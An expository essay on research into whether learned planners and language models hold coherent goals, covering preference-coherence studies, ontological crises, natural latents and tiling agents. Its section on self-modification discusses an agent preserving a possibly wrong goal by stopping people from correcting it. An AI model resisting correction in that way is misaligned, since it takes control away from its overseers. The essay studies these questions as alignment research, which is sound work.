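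A criterion can differ from the training reward and still be coherent. For example, a network that always preferred down to right would maximize a utility function with a small bonus for going down. In the experiment with the longer route, however, the network's choice changed with how much of each route was already in its memory, even though the board and both routes stayed the same. No utility function over routes can describe both choices. A function whose outcomes included the contents of the memory could, but it would be about the network's own calculations, and almost any behaviour can be described that way.

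The network's preference for finished puzzles is more consistent. It solves nearly all ordinary levels from widely varied starting positions, so it reliably steers towards having every box on a target. But this preference does little more than rank solved above unsolved, and it doesn't cover anything after the level ends.

On boards much larger than those used in training, the network fails because the activation of a path fades after 10 to 15 squares. It solves a zigzag level up to 15 by 15 but no larger. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain its plans by 1.2, it solved the same kind of level up to 25 by 25. The target had the same role in both cases, but the original signal was too weak to connect it to the box, so the failures on larger boards do not show that the network prefers something else.

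### A language model and a useless key

A language model's preferences are just as easy to confuse with limited ability. In one experiment, researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available reasoning model, move through grids to a goal square. It saw the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. In grids where a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

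The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of cases, but it picked up the useless key in 17%, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. In another layout, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one contained a useless key. The model collected the key 67% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of cases, compared with 75.5% when there was no key.

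Choosing the path with the key does no harm if the model is otherwise indifferent between paths, but a detour to a key that opens nothing wastes moves. The researchers suspect the model learned from descriptions of games that keys go with goals, and that its instructions did not reliably override this association. That could mean the model values keys, or that it wrongly expects to need one.

The researchers trained probes to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its activations. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 58% would have been optimal on the reconstructed one. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore come from a wrong picture of the grid. This evidence is correlational, since the researchers did not test whether changing the internal picture changes the moves.

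*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction formally, between a utility function over outcomes and a Q function, which also depends on what the agent expects to happen after each action. To infer the utility function from an agent's choices, an observer must also model those expectations. An observer therefore cannot tell how much the model values keys just from how many it collects.

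### Do larger models have more coherent preferences?

The best-known evidence that language models have coherent preferences comes from asking them what they prefer. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked which they would prefer. These are stated preferences, because choosing an outcome did not make it happen.

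The researchers asked each question in both orders and fitted a utility to every outcome. Because answers vary, each utility has an average μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average of 1.0, y has 0.4 and both have a variance of 0.18, the expression in brackets is 0.6 / 0.6 = 1, and the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better such utilities predict choices that were not used to fit them, the more coherent the preferences.

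The fit improved as models became more capable. Among sets of three outcomes, the largest models had circular preferences less than 1% of the time, whereas coin flips would produce them 25% of the time. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average value of their outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in these models.

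One critic reran part of the study and found that the results depended on the wording of the question. With the original wording, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life as much as about 6.2 American lives. That wording did not say what would happen to the people in the option the model rejected. When the critic added that they would die, the ratio fell to 1.7. The study's first author replied that the two wordings describe different states of the world, so their utilities need not match. But the author also agreed that the models do not contain a single utility function, and said that letting them reason before answering brought the ratios much closer to one.

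### Raising the stakes of one option

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object in *Incoherent Values?* that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices. They tested whether a model's preferences extend to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B.

They took 100 statements from the earlier study and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. Models then compared every version with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. A coherent model should choose a better version over a given unrelated statement at least as often as it chooses a worse one. On average, models did this without any reversals in only 59.5% of cases. Yet they usually recognized which version was better, picking it about 97% of the time when they compared two versions of the same statement directly.

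Larger models were not reliably better, but reasoning before answering helped every version of GPT-5.4:

| Model | No reversals, without reasoning | No reversals, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is both too strict and too lenient. One small dip anywhere among the seven versions counts as a failure, even if the general trend is right. A statistical test detected the right trend in 77% of cases. But a model that ignored the differences between versions would pass, because its choices would never reverse. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1% with reasoning, but its choices barely changed from one version to the next. The results are strong evidence against a single precise ranking, but weaker evidence about which models come closest to one.

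Other recent studies reach different conclusions because they test different kinds of consistency. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) predicts a model's decisions from the probabilities the model assigns to events, including in subject areas not used to fit the prediction. Predicting the decisions of more capable models accurately required less information about the setting. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that models choose coherently when the economic content of their options changes, but also react to features of the menu that should not matter.

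In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for numerical judgments on a person's behalf, such as how much someone would pay for a flight or a hotel. No single utility function came close to reproducing the answers. This is a serious problem for software that uses such numbers to choose for people. It is less relevant to the revival argument, because a model could have consistent preferences of its own and still guess inconsistently about someone else's.

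### Choices that have consequences

Stated preferences matter for the revival argument only if they affect what a system does. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks, such as sorting 40 words or sorting 80, and then do the one they chose. Models chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative, even when the two kinds of work required answers of similar length. This difference was larger in more capable models.

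The models also chose between questions to answer. More capable models had fewer circular preferences, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the frequency of cycles. Part of this may come from weaker models that tend to choose the first option listed, or the second, whatever it is. Without the models most prone to this, the correlation was −0.60 for questions and only −0.25 for professional tasks, which was no longer statistically significant. Wang and colleagues prefer the full results, because a model whose choice depends on the order of the options is incoherent whatever the cause. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders, which treats the same tendency as indifference.

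Wang and colleagues argue that developers did not obviously train for some of these preferences. For instance, AI companies want models that do tedious work, but the models avoid it. This preference resembles a mesa-objective because it differs from what the developers wanted. But the preferences concern what the model does next. A model can consistently choose to sort 40 words instead of 80 without caring about anything that happens after it finishes, so these results are weak evidence of how it ranks distant outcomes.

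Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, came closer to testing whether a ranking of distant outcomes guides present action. They first fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted new choices with 94.4% accuracy. Then, for a competition, they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. If a text won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who did not know about the outcomes compared the texts.

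The judges preferred the text written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the models were told directly how important it was to do well, the judges preferred the resulting text in 76.8% of comparisons, so the models were able to write better. The models also responded to what the sponsor would fund. When the money would go to a harmful cause, the judges preferred their text over text written with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time.

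An expected utility maximizer that believed the offer and could easily improve its chances would try harder for an outcome it valued more. The models may not have believed the offer, and writing a single text gives them little opportunity to plan far ahead. Even so, the experiment shows that a model can rank outcomes very consistently when asked, yet not use that ranking to decide how well to work.

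### Evaluations inside language models

The closest parallel in a language model to the Sokoban network's path values comes from *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026). The study fitted utilities to the choices two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, made between tasks. A linear probe could predict these utilities from the models' activations. Mazeika and colleagues had earlier predicted stated preferences with similar probes, which worked better in larger models.

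These evaluations depend on which persona, or character, the model is playing. Developers train models to act as a helpful assistant by default, but a prompt can make them play someone else. When the researchers strengthened the activation pattern for a favourable evaluation in a model playing an evil persona, the model became more evil. The pattern therefore seems to represent what the current character considers good. A model could have a coherent ranking within each persona but no ranking that all of them share.

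Researchers understand the evaluations in language models far less well than those in the Sokoban network. Probes show that a language model represents how favourable an option is, but not that it uses this to compare long plans.

### Do models make systematic mistakes?

Preferences are not the only place to look for coherence. If a capable model pursued the wrong goal, its mistakes should tend in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far this is true by running models on the same task many times and dividing their errors into two parts:

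error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the average answer, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. Suppose the correct answer is 0. A model that always answers 2 has a squared error of 4, all of it from bias. A model that answers 2 half the time and −2 the other half also has a squared error of 4, but its average is correct, so all of its error comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

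The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software faults and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of error that came from variance. The difficulty of the questions does not fully explain this, because errors were also less systematic in longer attempts than in shorter attempts at the same question, although accuracy was about the same.

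In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more systematic than smaller models' on easy questions but at least as erratic on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

The finding about longer reasoning seems to conflict with Ajayi and colleagues' result that reasoning makes preferences more consistent, possibly because the two studies made different comparisons. Ajayi and colleagues compared models with reasoning switched on and off, while Hägele and colleagues compared attempts that happened to be longer or shorter. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, most models also became slightly more consistent. An unusually long attempt may be a sign that the model's reasoning has gone wrong.

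A model's errors can also vary widely even when its preferences are consistent. An archer with an unsteady hand, for example, misses in all directions but still wants to hit the target. Bias can come from a false belief as easily as from a wrong goal. The results therefore suggest that models often fail to carry out long tasks consistently, but they do not show whether models have coherent goals.

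Hägele and colleagues connected this to mesa-optimizers in another experiment. They trained transformers of different sizes to imitate an optimizer that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a simple mathematical function. Larger models came closer to the lowest point. As the models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which means they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

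The objective in this experiment was correct, so less bias meant a better result. Hägele and colleagues warn that this would change if people trained a model on an objective that did not match what they wanted. As models became more capable, their random errors and their departures from the training objective could both shrink, and most of the remaining error would come from the objective itself.

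## Whether a learned planner can face an ontological crisis

A planner's goal can also go wrong after training has shaped it, if the planner starts describing the world in terms that no longer fit the goal, as de Blanc's agent did when it adopted quantum physics. The revival argument covers ontological crises only if this can happen to learned planners too.

### Translating a goal into a new ontology

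De Blanc assumed that the agent's goal is a utility function U, which gives a number to every state in its old ontology. The new ontology has different states, and U is not defined on them. De Blanc proposed looking for a map φ from each new state to the old state it most resembles. The agent can then value a new state by translating it with φ and applying U to the result, so the translated goal is U ∘ φ.

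Few states match exactly, so φ gives the probability that a new state corresponds to each old one. If a new state has a 0.7 probability of corresponding to an old state worth 1, and otherwise corresponds to one worth 0, its value is 0.7.

To find φ, de Blanc used only the structure of the two models, not the names of their states. Both models have a finite number of hidden states. Each action leads from one state to another with certain probabilities, and each state produces sensor readings with certain probabilities. The agent's actions and sensors are the same in both models.

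A good translation should let either model stand in for the other. De Blanc therefore looked for a second map as well, from old states to new ones. He called it φ⁻¹, although it need not exactly undo φ. He chose the pair of maps that minimizes the sum of these mismatches:

- For each action, the new model predicts the next state. The agent can also translate its state into the old ontology, predict the result there and translate back. The mismatch is the difference between the two predictions.
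- The same comparison applies in the other direction, with the new model standing in for the old one.
- Each model also predicts sensor readings, which should agree with the readings that the other model predicts for the translated state.

De Blanc measured the differences with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is zero when two sets of probabilities agree, and it grows when the translated prediction gives a low probability to something that is likely under the original model.

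### The corridor

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, so the two middle places look the same. Its goal is to stand at the right end, which gives U = (0, 0, 0, 1).

This is the agent's matrix for moving right. Each column is a starting place, and its entries are the probabilities of arriving at each place.

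| | From 1 | From 2 | From 3 | From 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| To 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| To 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| To 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The matrix for moving left follows the same pattern in reverse. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five places. Its new matrices have one more row and column, and three middle places now look the same. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. Different runs stopped at different solutions, and the best of ten gave this φ:

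| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends of the new corridor correspond to the ends of the old one. The new centre has no clear counterpart and corresponds to each of the old middle places with a probability of about one half. Multiplying U by this matrix translates the goal:

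(0, 0, 0, 1) × φ = (0, 0, 0, 0, 1)

The agent should therefore stand at the right end of the longer corridor. De Blanc considered this the most natural answer, though he thought standing one step short of the end might be just about defensible, since the corridor is longer than the agent expected.

For example, moving right from the first place in the new model always leads to the second. Under the translation, the agent starts at old place 1 and moves to old place 2. Translating back with φ⁻¹ gives new place 2 a probability of only 0.715, with most of the rest on the centre. The divergence from this mismatch is ln(1 / 0.715), or about 0.34, whereas a perfect translation would give 0.

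The goal carries over easily because the agent's sensors distinguish the right end from the other places. If the agent had instead wanted to stand in the second place from the left, the same φ would translate that goal into (0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0), making the centre worth about half as much as the second place. The agent had no preference about a centre before, because its old corridor had no centre. De Blanc noted that translating in one direction and then back nearly recovers the original place. This is true at the ends, but an agent that starts in the centre returns there with a probability of only about 28%.

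De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large ontologies. The method also assumes that someone has written down both models and the goal, which nobody has done for a trained network.

### What a crisis requires

The corridor agent runs into trouble because three things are true of it:

- Its goal refers to states or objects in its model of the world.
- It can replace that model with one that has different states or objects.
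- Its goal does not change along with the model.

De Blanc noted that an agent can avoid the problem if its goal refers only to its percepts, the signals it receives from its sensors. A new theory of physics does not change which signals are possible. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent, works this way because it maximizes the values that arrive through a reward channel. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent want it to change the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for such changes, and the agent might learn to manipulate the signal.

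Another idea is to let the agent build any model but evaluate outcomes only in its original concepts. The agent would still need a translation, because to value a predicted outcome it would have to work out which of those concepts apply.

### The Sokoban network on larger boards

The Sokoban network hardly meets any of these conditions. Its weights do not change during play, so its channels keep the same meanings from one level to the next. It cannot discover that a box is really something else. Its goal is also close to a goal about percepts. The network sees the whole board as a picture with one pixel per square, coloured differently for targets and boxes, and this picture shows whether every box is on a target. The values that represent planned pushes also determine which path the network chooses, so it has no separate goal that could stay the same while its model changed.

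The closest anyone has come to changing this network's ontology is running it on larger boards. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the original network could not process them. Its planning layers apply the same kernels to every square, so they work on a board of any size, but its final block accepts only the values from a 10-by-10 board. The team replaced this block with small probes that read the next move from the planning layers. On ordinary boards, the probes chose the same move as the original block 77.9% of the time.

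With the probes, the network solved 64 of 484 levels that were longer than 10 squares in both directions. It solved 221 of 486 levels from the same collection that fit the original limits. The largest levels it solved had three to four times the area of its training levels.

In their 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues also enlarged the level they had used to test pruning. The network solved it at 20 by 20 but not at 30 by 30 or 40 by 40, because its paths faded as they did on large zigzag levels. It solved the 40-by-40 version after the researchers strengthened the kernels that extend its plans. The main text gives the factor as 1.4, but according to the appendix, 1.2 was enough, and with 1.4 the plan on a 40-by-40 board got stuck in a loop while activations elsewhere changed chaotically. The appendix is more detailed, so 1.2 is probably the factor that solved the level.

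A simple calculation suggests why the factor matters. Suppose a signal keeps 80% of its strength with each square it travels, so that about 3.5% is left after 15 squares. Multiplying the kernels by 1.2 raises the share kept to 96%, which leaves 54% after 15 squares. Multiplying them by 1.4 raises it to 112%, so signals grow with every square, including those on wrong paths. The 80% is invented, and the real network limits how large its values can get, but both of the network's failures follow this pattern.

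Neither de Blanc nor Taufeeque and colleagues compared the corridor with the larger boards. In both cases, there are more places than before and the goal carries over. But a larger board is a much milder change, because it only adds squares of a kind the network already represents, and boxes, walls and pushes work as before. A translation would match each kind of object with itself, and nothing on the new board is ambiguous in the way the corridor's centre is. The corridor agent also had to correct its beliefs about a place it already knew, while the Sokoban network received a different board.

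The final block comes closer to a crisis because it required exactly 100 squares and had no defined output for a larger board. However, this block turns a finished plan into a move, so the missing translation was from the plan to the next action, and the researchers supplied it. The network kept building paths from boxes to targets as before.

A real change of ontology would affect what counts as a box. For example, each box might turn out to consist of two halves, so that a push could leave one half on a target and the other beside it. The goal of getting every box onto a target could then mean several things, and nothing in the network's training would favour one of them.

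### Models whose concepts change

Some networks could form new concepts even with frozen weights. A language model's weights also stay fixed while people use it, but its activations depend on the whole conversation so far. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the activations of Gemma-3-27B that separates true answers from false ones. After they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of reversed answers, false answers lay towards the "true" end of the direction. A direction for ethical answers reversed in the same way.

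The direction might have tracked which answer the model was supposed to give, so Lampinen and colleagues looked for a new direction that stayed correct on opposite day and tested it during conversations. In a conversation about whether the model was conscious, the representation of basic science facts barely changed, but the representation of questions about the model's own experience reversed. This happened even when the researchers replayed a script written by another model. The effect was much weaker when the prompt presented the material as a science fiction story.

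These changes resemble playing a new character more than adopting a new physics. The model still has the concept of conscious experience but treats different statements about it as true. Such changes could still make it hard to track a goal inside a model, because a probe that detects the goal at the start of a conversation may detect something else by the end. Lampinen and colleagues also found that pushing the activations in the same direction could have very different effects at different points in a conversation.

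Other evidence suggests that relations between concepts are more stable than the concepts' individual representations. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, compared 23 models from six families. They placed about 1,000 words in short prompts about, for example, how a thing looks or feels, and measured how each word's representation moved. No single direction explained more than 15% of the variation. But words that moved in similar ways in one model tended to do so in the others, so they could use one model to predict movements in another better than chance. Agreement was greater among more capable models.

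Further training can change concepts more deeply. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a feature that researchers find at one stage of training may not have a counterpart at another. Features for particular words and other surface patterns tend to form first, and more abstract ones later. Some abilities appear and then disappear while the model's predictions are still improving. An explanation that is correct for one version of a model may therefore be wrong for the next.

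Training can replace a model's concepts, although the model doesn't replace them itself. Whether its goal remains defined in the old concepts probably depends on the kind of training. A system that keeps receiving rewards learns what to do in terms of its current concepts. A mismatch between goal and concepts seems more likely when training improves how a model represents the world without rewarding any of its choices. This might happen if developers train an existing agent to predict text about a new subject.

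### Changing together, or shifting unnoticed

A network whose goal and world model share the same weights may never face an ontological crisis. When its model changes, its way of evaluating plans changes too, so it never has an old goal that doesn't fit its new model. This would support the bounded-tool view, since there would be no old goal to translate.

A theory from cognitive science supports the idea that goals and models develop together. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) propose that an agent groups experiences into one state if they are equally good for its goal. Someone who only wants to reach a park can treat every route there as the same. If they also want coffee, they need to separate the routes that pass a café from those that don't. On this account, the goal determines which differences an agent's description of the world includes,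 so the agent doesn't form the description first and add the goal later.

But the theory explains how a new goal produces new categories, whereas an ontological crisis begins with new facts. Amir and colleagues assume for simplicity that the agent's model of its environment stays fixed, so they don't consider what happens when the agent discovers its model was wrong.

A system can also avoid a crisis without keeping its goal. Suppose a system learned to protect fish when its concept of a fish included whales, and later learned to distinguish the two. It may go on protecting both, or only the animals it now classes as fish. Either way, it can make competent plans, so nobody would notice a problem until a whale needed protection.

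An entangled goal could be worse in one respect than the problem de Blanc described. His agent cannot plan until it has translated its goal, which at least makes the problem visible. A neural network computes an output for any input of the right size, so it would probably keep acting without translating its goal.

### Which concepts survive a change of ontology

How likely such a shift is depends partly on whether the concepts in a goal have counterparts in the new ontology. Wentworth raised this question about human values in the essay *The Pointers Problem*. People mostly care about things they infer rather than perceive directly, such as whether a stranger is happy. Statisticians call these latent variables. People care about the things themselves, not only their own estimates of them. If an AI system deceived you into thinking the stranger was happy, it would not have given you what you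 wanted.

But some latent variables don't correspond to anything in the world. Someone may want ghosts to be happy, not just to seem happy. If there are no ghosts, no state of the world satisfies that wish. An AI system that tries to help this person will make wrong predictions if it uses their model of the world. If it uses a better model, the person's goal may refer to things that the model doesn't contain.

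This is de Blanc's problem, but with two agents instead of one agent at two times, and it may have no single correct solution. Readers discussing the essay considered someone who justifies almost all their values by whether those values please the ancestors, and who then stops believing that the ancestors still exist. The new facts do not determine whether this person should give up those values, keep them for other reasons, reinterpret what it means to please an ancestor, or keep most of the values and drop a few that now seem distorted.

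Other concepts should survive. Wentworth's example is a tree. An alien with a very different model of the world could still notice that trees form a repeating pattern and that examining one helps to predict others. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, made this idea precise. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different latent variables. The first agent's variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

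- **Mediation:** once you know the variable, one part of the observations tells you nothing more about another.
- **Redundancy:** each part of the observations is enough to determine the variable by itself.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. You can measure it in any large enough region, which satisfies redundancy. Once you know it, knowing the detailed state of one region doesn't help you predict the detailed state of a distant one, which satisfies mediation.

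Wentworth and Lorell proved that a natural latent is a function of the other agent's variable, provided that this variable also satisfies mediation. Suppose the other agent's variable did not determine the temperature. Someone who knew that variable could then measure one region to find the temperature, and so learn something about the other region. But mediation means that one region gives no information about the other once the variable is known, so the variable must determine the temperature.

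They also proved the converse, that a concept guaranteed to translate in every case must be recoverable from either region alone, which is the redundancy condition. This follows because the other agent could use the full state of either region as its variable.

De Blanc's agent also wanted to control temperature. It can keep that goal even if its new physics no longer treats atoms as basic objects, as long as the old and new physics agree about the relevant measurements. They don't have to agree about anything else, and the theorem still holds approximately if its conditions are nearly met. The theorem gives no such guarantee for a goal about the happiness of ghosts, because no observation determines how happy ghosts are.

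The theorem does not cover the many goals that do not concern natural latents. Where it does apply, it guarantees only that a translation exists, and a learned planner might fail to find that translation or might not use it when choosing what to do. Hu and colleagues found encouraging evidence that models share concepts widely, but those models learned from similar human text, and the researchers studied the meanings of words rather than goals.

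### Can researchers separate a network's goal from its world model?

When a planner's world model changes, its goal can stay the same only if it is at least partly separate from the model. Early agent foundations work assumed that it was. The essay *deconfusing ontology in ai alignment* doubts that minds first build a picture of the world and then decide what to do with it. It argues that this view comes from how thinking feels from the inside and may not fit modern neural networks. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that researchers can recover a world model from a sufficiently general agent's behaviour, but this doesn't show where the goal is.

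The best evidence for some separation comes from a network that finds cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* that 11 of the 128 channels in a middle layer track the cheese's location. They replaced the values in these channels with values from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the network's most likely move at a key junction changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

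Changing a single activation out of 32,768 often sent the network to a different part of the maze. However, no edit worked as well as moving the cheese, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network's representations of its goal are redundant and spread out, but that people can partly redirect them.

The edits may have changed something closer to a belief than to a goal. A person who wants cheese will also walk to a different place if you convince them that the cheese is there. The edits show that the network stores the cheese's location separately from the maze's walls, but not that it stores the pursuit of cheese separately from the concept of cheese, which is what matters in an ontological crisis. The same limitation applies to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026),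 which found that a language model moving through a grid represents a rough map that includes its own position and the goal's.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives evidence against separation. It describes training up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then training classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers failed. The paper argues that so many different weights can serve the same goal that the goal leaves no recognizable trace. But the small networks were themselves simple classifiers that did not plan, and a goal that can't be read from the weights may still be readable from the activations while a network runs.

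*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes goals as representations that combine flexibly with new knowledge. Psychologists have a behavioural test for whether an animal's actions depend on such a goal. Suppose a rat has learned to run to a certain place in a maze for water, and experimenters then move the water. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, its behaviour was directed at the water. If it keeps going there, it was following a habit. The test does not show what happens to the goal when the concept of water itself changes.

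### An experiment that could tell the possibilities apart

To test this, researchers would need to change a planner's concepts without rewarding it for any new choice. They could build a small version of the fish and whales case. A network first learns to collect berries in a maze. Berries on dark soil eventually sprout and berries on pale soil rot, but the training levels end before either happens. The network can see the soil but has no reason to distinguish two kinds of berry.

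The researchers then train it only to predict what happens next in longer levels, without any reward. To predict well, it must learn that there are two kinds of berry. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes a way to check whether it has, using a crosscoder, which learns one set of features for several versions of a model and reveals which features persist, appear or disappear. This could show whether the original berry feature survived, split in two or vanished.

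Finally, the researchers let the network collect berries again, still without further training on rewards. They also edit whatever remains of the original berry feature, to see if it still steers the network. The outcomes would point to different explanations:

| Behaviour after learning to predict | Effect of editing the old berry feature | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Collects both kinds equally | Still redirects the network | A partly separate goal carried over |
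| Collects both kinds equally | Little or none | Goal and model changed together, and the goal survived |
| Competently collects mainly one kind | Little or none | Goal and model changed together, and the goal shifted |
| Stops collecting berries but can still reach a place the researchers mark | Still active, but no longer linked to either kind | The goal stayed behind, as in an ontological crisis |

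Both kinds of berry earned the same reward in the original levels, so a new preference for one of them would be a shift. The network might also stop collecting berries because the extra training damaged its skills. To check for this, the researchers could give other copies the same amount of prediction training on the original short levels. They would also need to repeat the experiment from many random starting points. If different networks came to prefer different kinds of berry, their original goal would not have determined the outcome.

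The researchers could then make the translation harder, for example by replacing berries with clusters of seeds that the network can break apart. At some point the original reward would no longer imply a correct answer, and they would have to decide what the old goal should mean before they could call any result a shift.

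## Whether a learned planner would want to change itself

In the berry experiment, researchers alter a network's concepts and then watch what it does. An agent that could alter itself, or build its own replacement, would have to judge such changes before making them. The old worry about reflective stability is that an agent able to change its goals or its way of deciding might remove whatever had made it safe. A stable agent could also be dangerous if its goal were slightly wrong, because it would have a reason to stop people from correcting it.

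### Reasons to stay the same and reasons to change

A planner judges a proposed change to itself by its current criterion. Suppose a delivery agent plans a month ahead and values only the number of parcels it delivers. It expects to deliver 1,000 if it stays as it is, 1,200 if it improves its route-finding, and 50 if it adopts the goal of keeping the warehouse tidy. It would be content with its work after adopting the tidying goal, but it compares the options before changing, so it accepts the better route-finding and rejects the new goal.

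The argument depends on the agent's planning horizon. If the agent valued only today's parcels, it would have no reason to object to a new goal that took effect tomorrow.

An agent can also have a reason to change how it decides. Demski and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth

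0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45.

Once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses $10, so an agent that decides by what it now knows will refuse. If it foresees this before the flip, the same way of deciding gives it a reason to modify itself into an agent that pays, because the change gains it $45 on average.

Demski and colleagues define stability in terms of trust. An agent trusts a later agent if, given the opportunity, it does not prefer to modify that agent. The later agent can be the same system or a separate successor. A set of properties tiles if earlier agents with those properties trust the later ones.

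### Why trust based on proof fails

In the simplest version of the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a parent agent and the child it might build both rely on a formal system T, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic. The child acts only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe. The parent wants to conclude that whatever the child does will be safe.

The parent cannot reach this conclusion by checking each action in advance, because a child worth building will find plans that the parent could not. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle. The parent therefore needs a general rule that if T proves an action is safe, then the action is safe.

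Löb's theorem rules this out. Write □φ for "T proves φ". By the theorem, if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. So T can prove that a proof of φ in T would guarantee φ only if T can already prove φ.

To see why, suppose T proves □φ → φ for some statement φ. Any system strong enough for arithmetic can express sentences about its own proofs. One of these is a sentence L that is equivalent to □L → φ, or "if T proves L, then φ". T can then reason as follows:

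1. If T proves L, it also proves the equivalent sentence: □L → □(□L → φ).
2. If T also proves that it proves L, it can combine the two and prove φ: □L → (□□L → □φ).
3. T can check proofs, so if it proves L, it can prove that it does: □L → □□L.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □L → □φ.
5. By the assumption that □φ → φ, this becomes □L → φ.
6. Step 5 is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L. It can check this proof, which gives □L.
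7. Steps 5 and 6 give φ.

If φ is "draining the reactor's coolant is safe", a parent that trusted T's proofs about every action could follow these steps to prove φ without knowing anything about reactors. It could prove the same of every other action. A consistent parent therefore cannot have this general trust in a child that reasons as it does, a result called the Löbian obstacle.

A parent can trust a child that uses a weaker system than its own. For example, adding to a system T the assumption that T's proofs are reliable gives a stronger system, T+1, and a parent that uses T+1 can trust a child that uses T. But that child can trust only a child with an even weaker system. If a line of agents starts with T+3, this trust can extend for only three generations, and each generation can prove less than the one before.

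Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around this. In one, an agent trusts its child's proofs as long as an unspecified number k is above zero, and k falls by one with each generation. Because k can start arbitrarily large, the number of generations can be too, but it is unclear what k would mean to a real agent. In another, agents can keep trusting successors of equal strength, but they also believe that a standard foundation of mathematics contradicts itself.

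### Agents that reason by probability

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski and colleagues built on this with tiling results for updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent takes the action it would have committed to before it learned what situation it was in. It pays the $10 in counterfactual mugging, so it does not need to modify itself first.

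One version, UDT 1.1, chooses a complete policy at the start, with a response to every possible observation. Suppose one policy is to solder a new circuit into the agent's body that will make it turn left at the next junction, and another is to pretend to solder and then turn left anyway. The two look identical from outside. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, meaning that only outward behaviour affects the result, so the two policies are equally good. Every self-modifying policy has an equivalent that only pretends to self-modify, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

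Demski and colleagues were not satisfied with this proof. An agent that makes every decision in one enormous calculation has no later decisions to trust, and nobody could build a capable agent that way.

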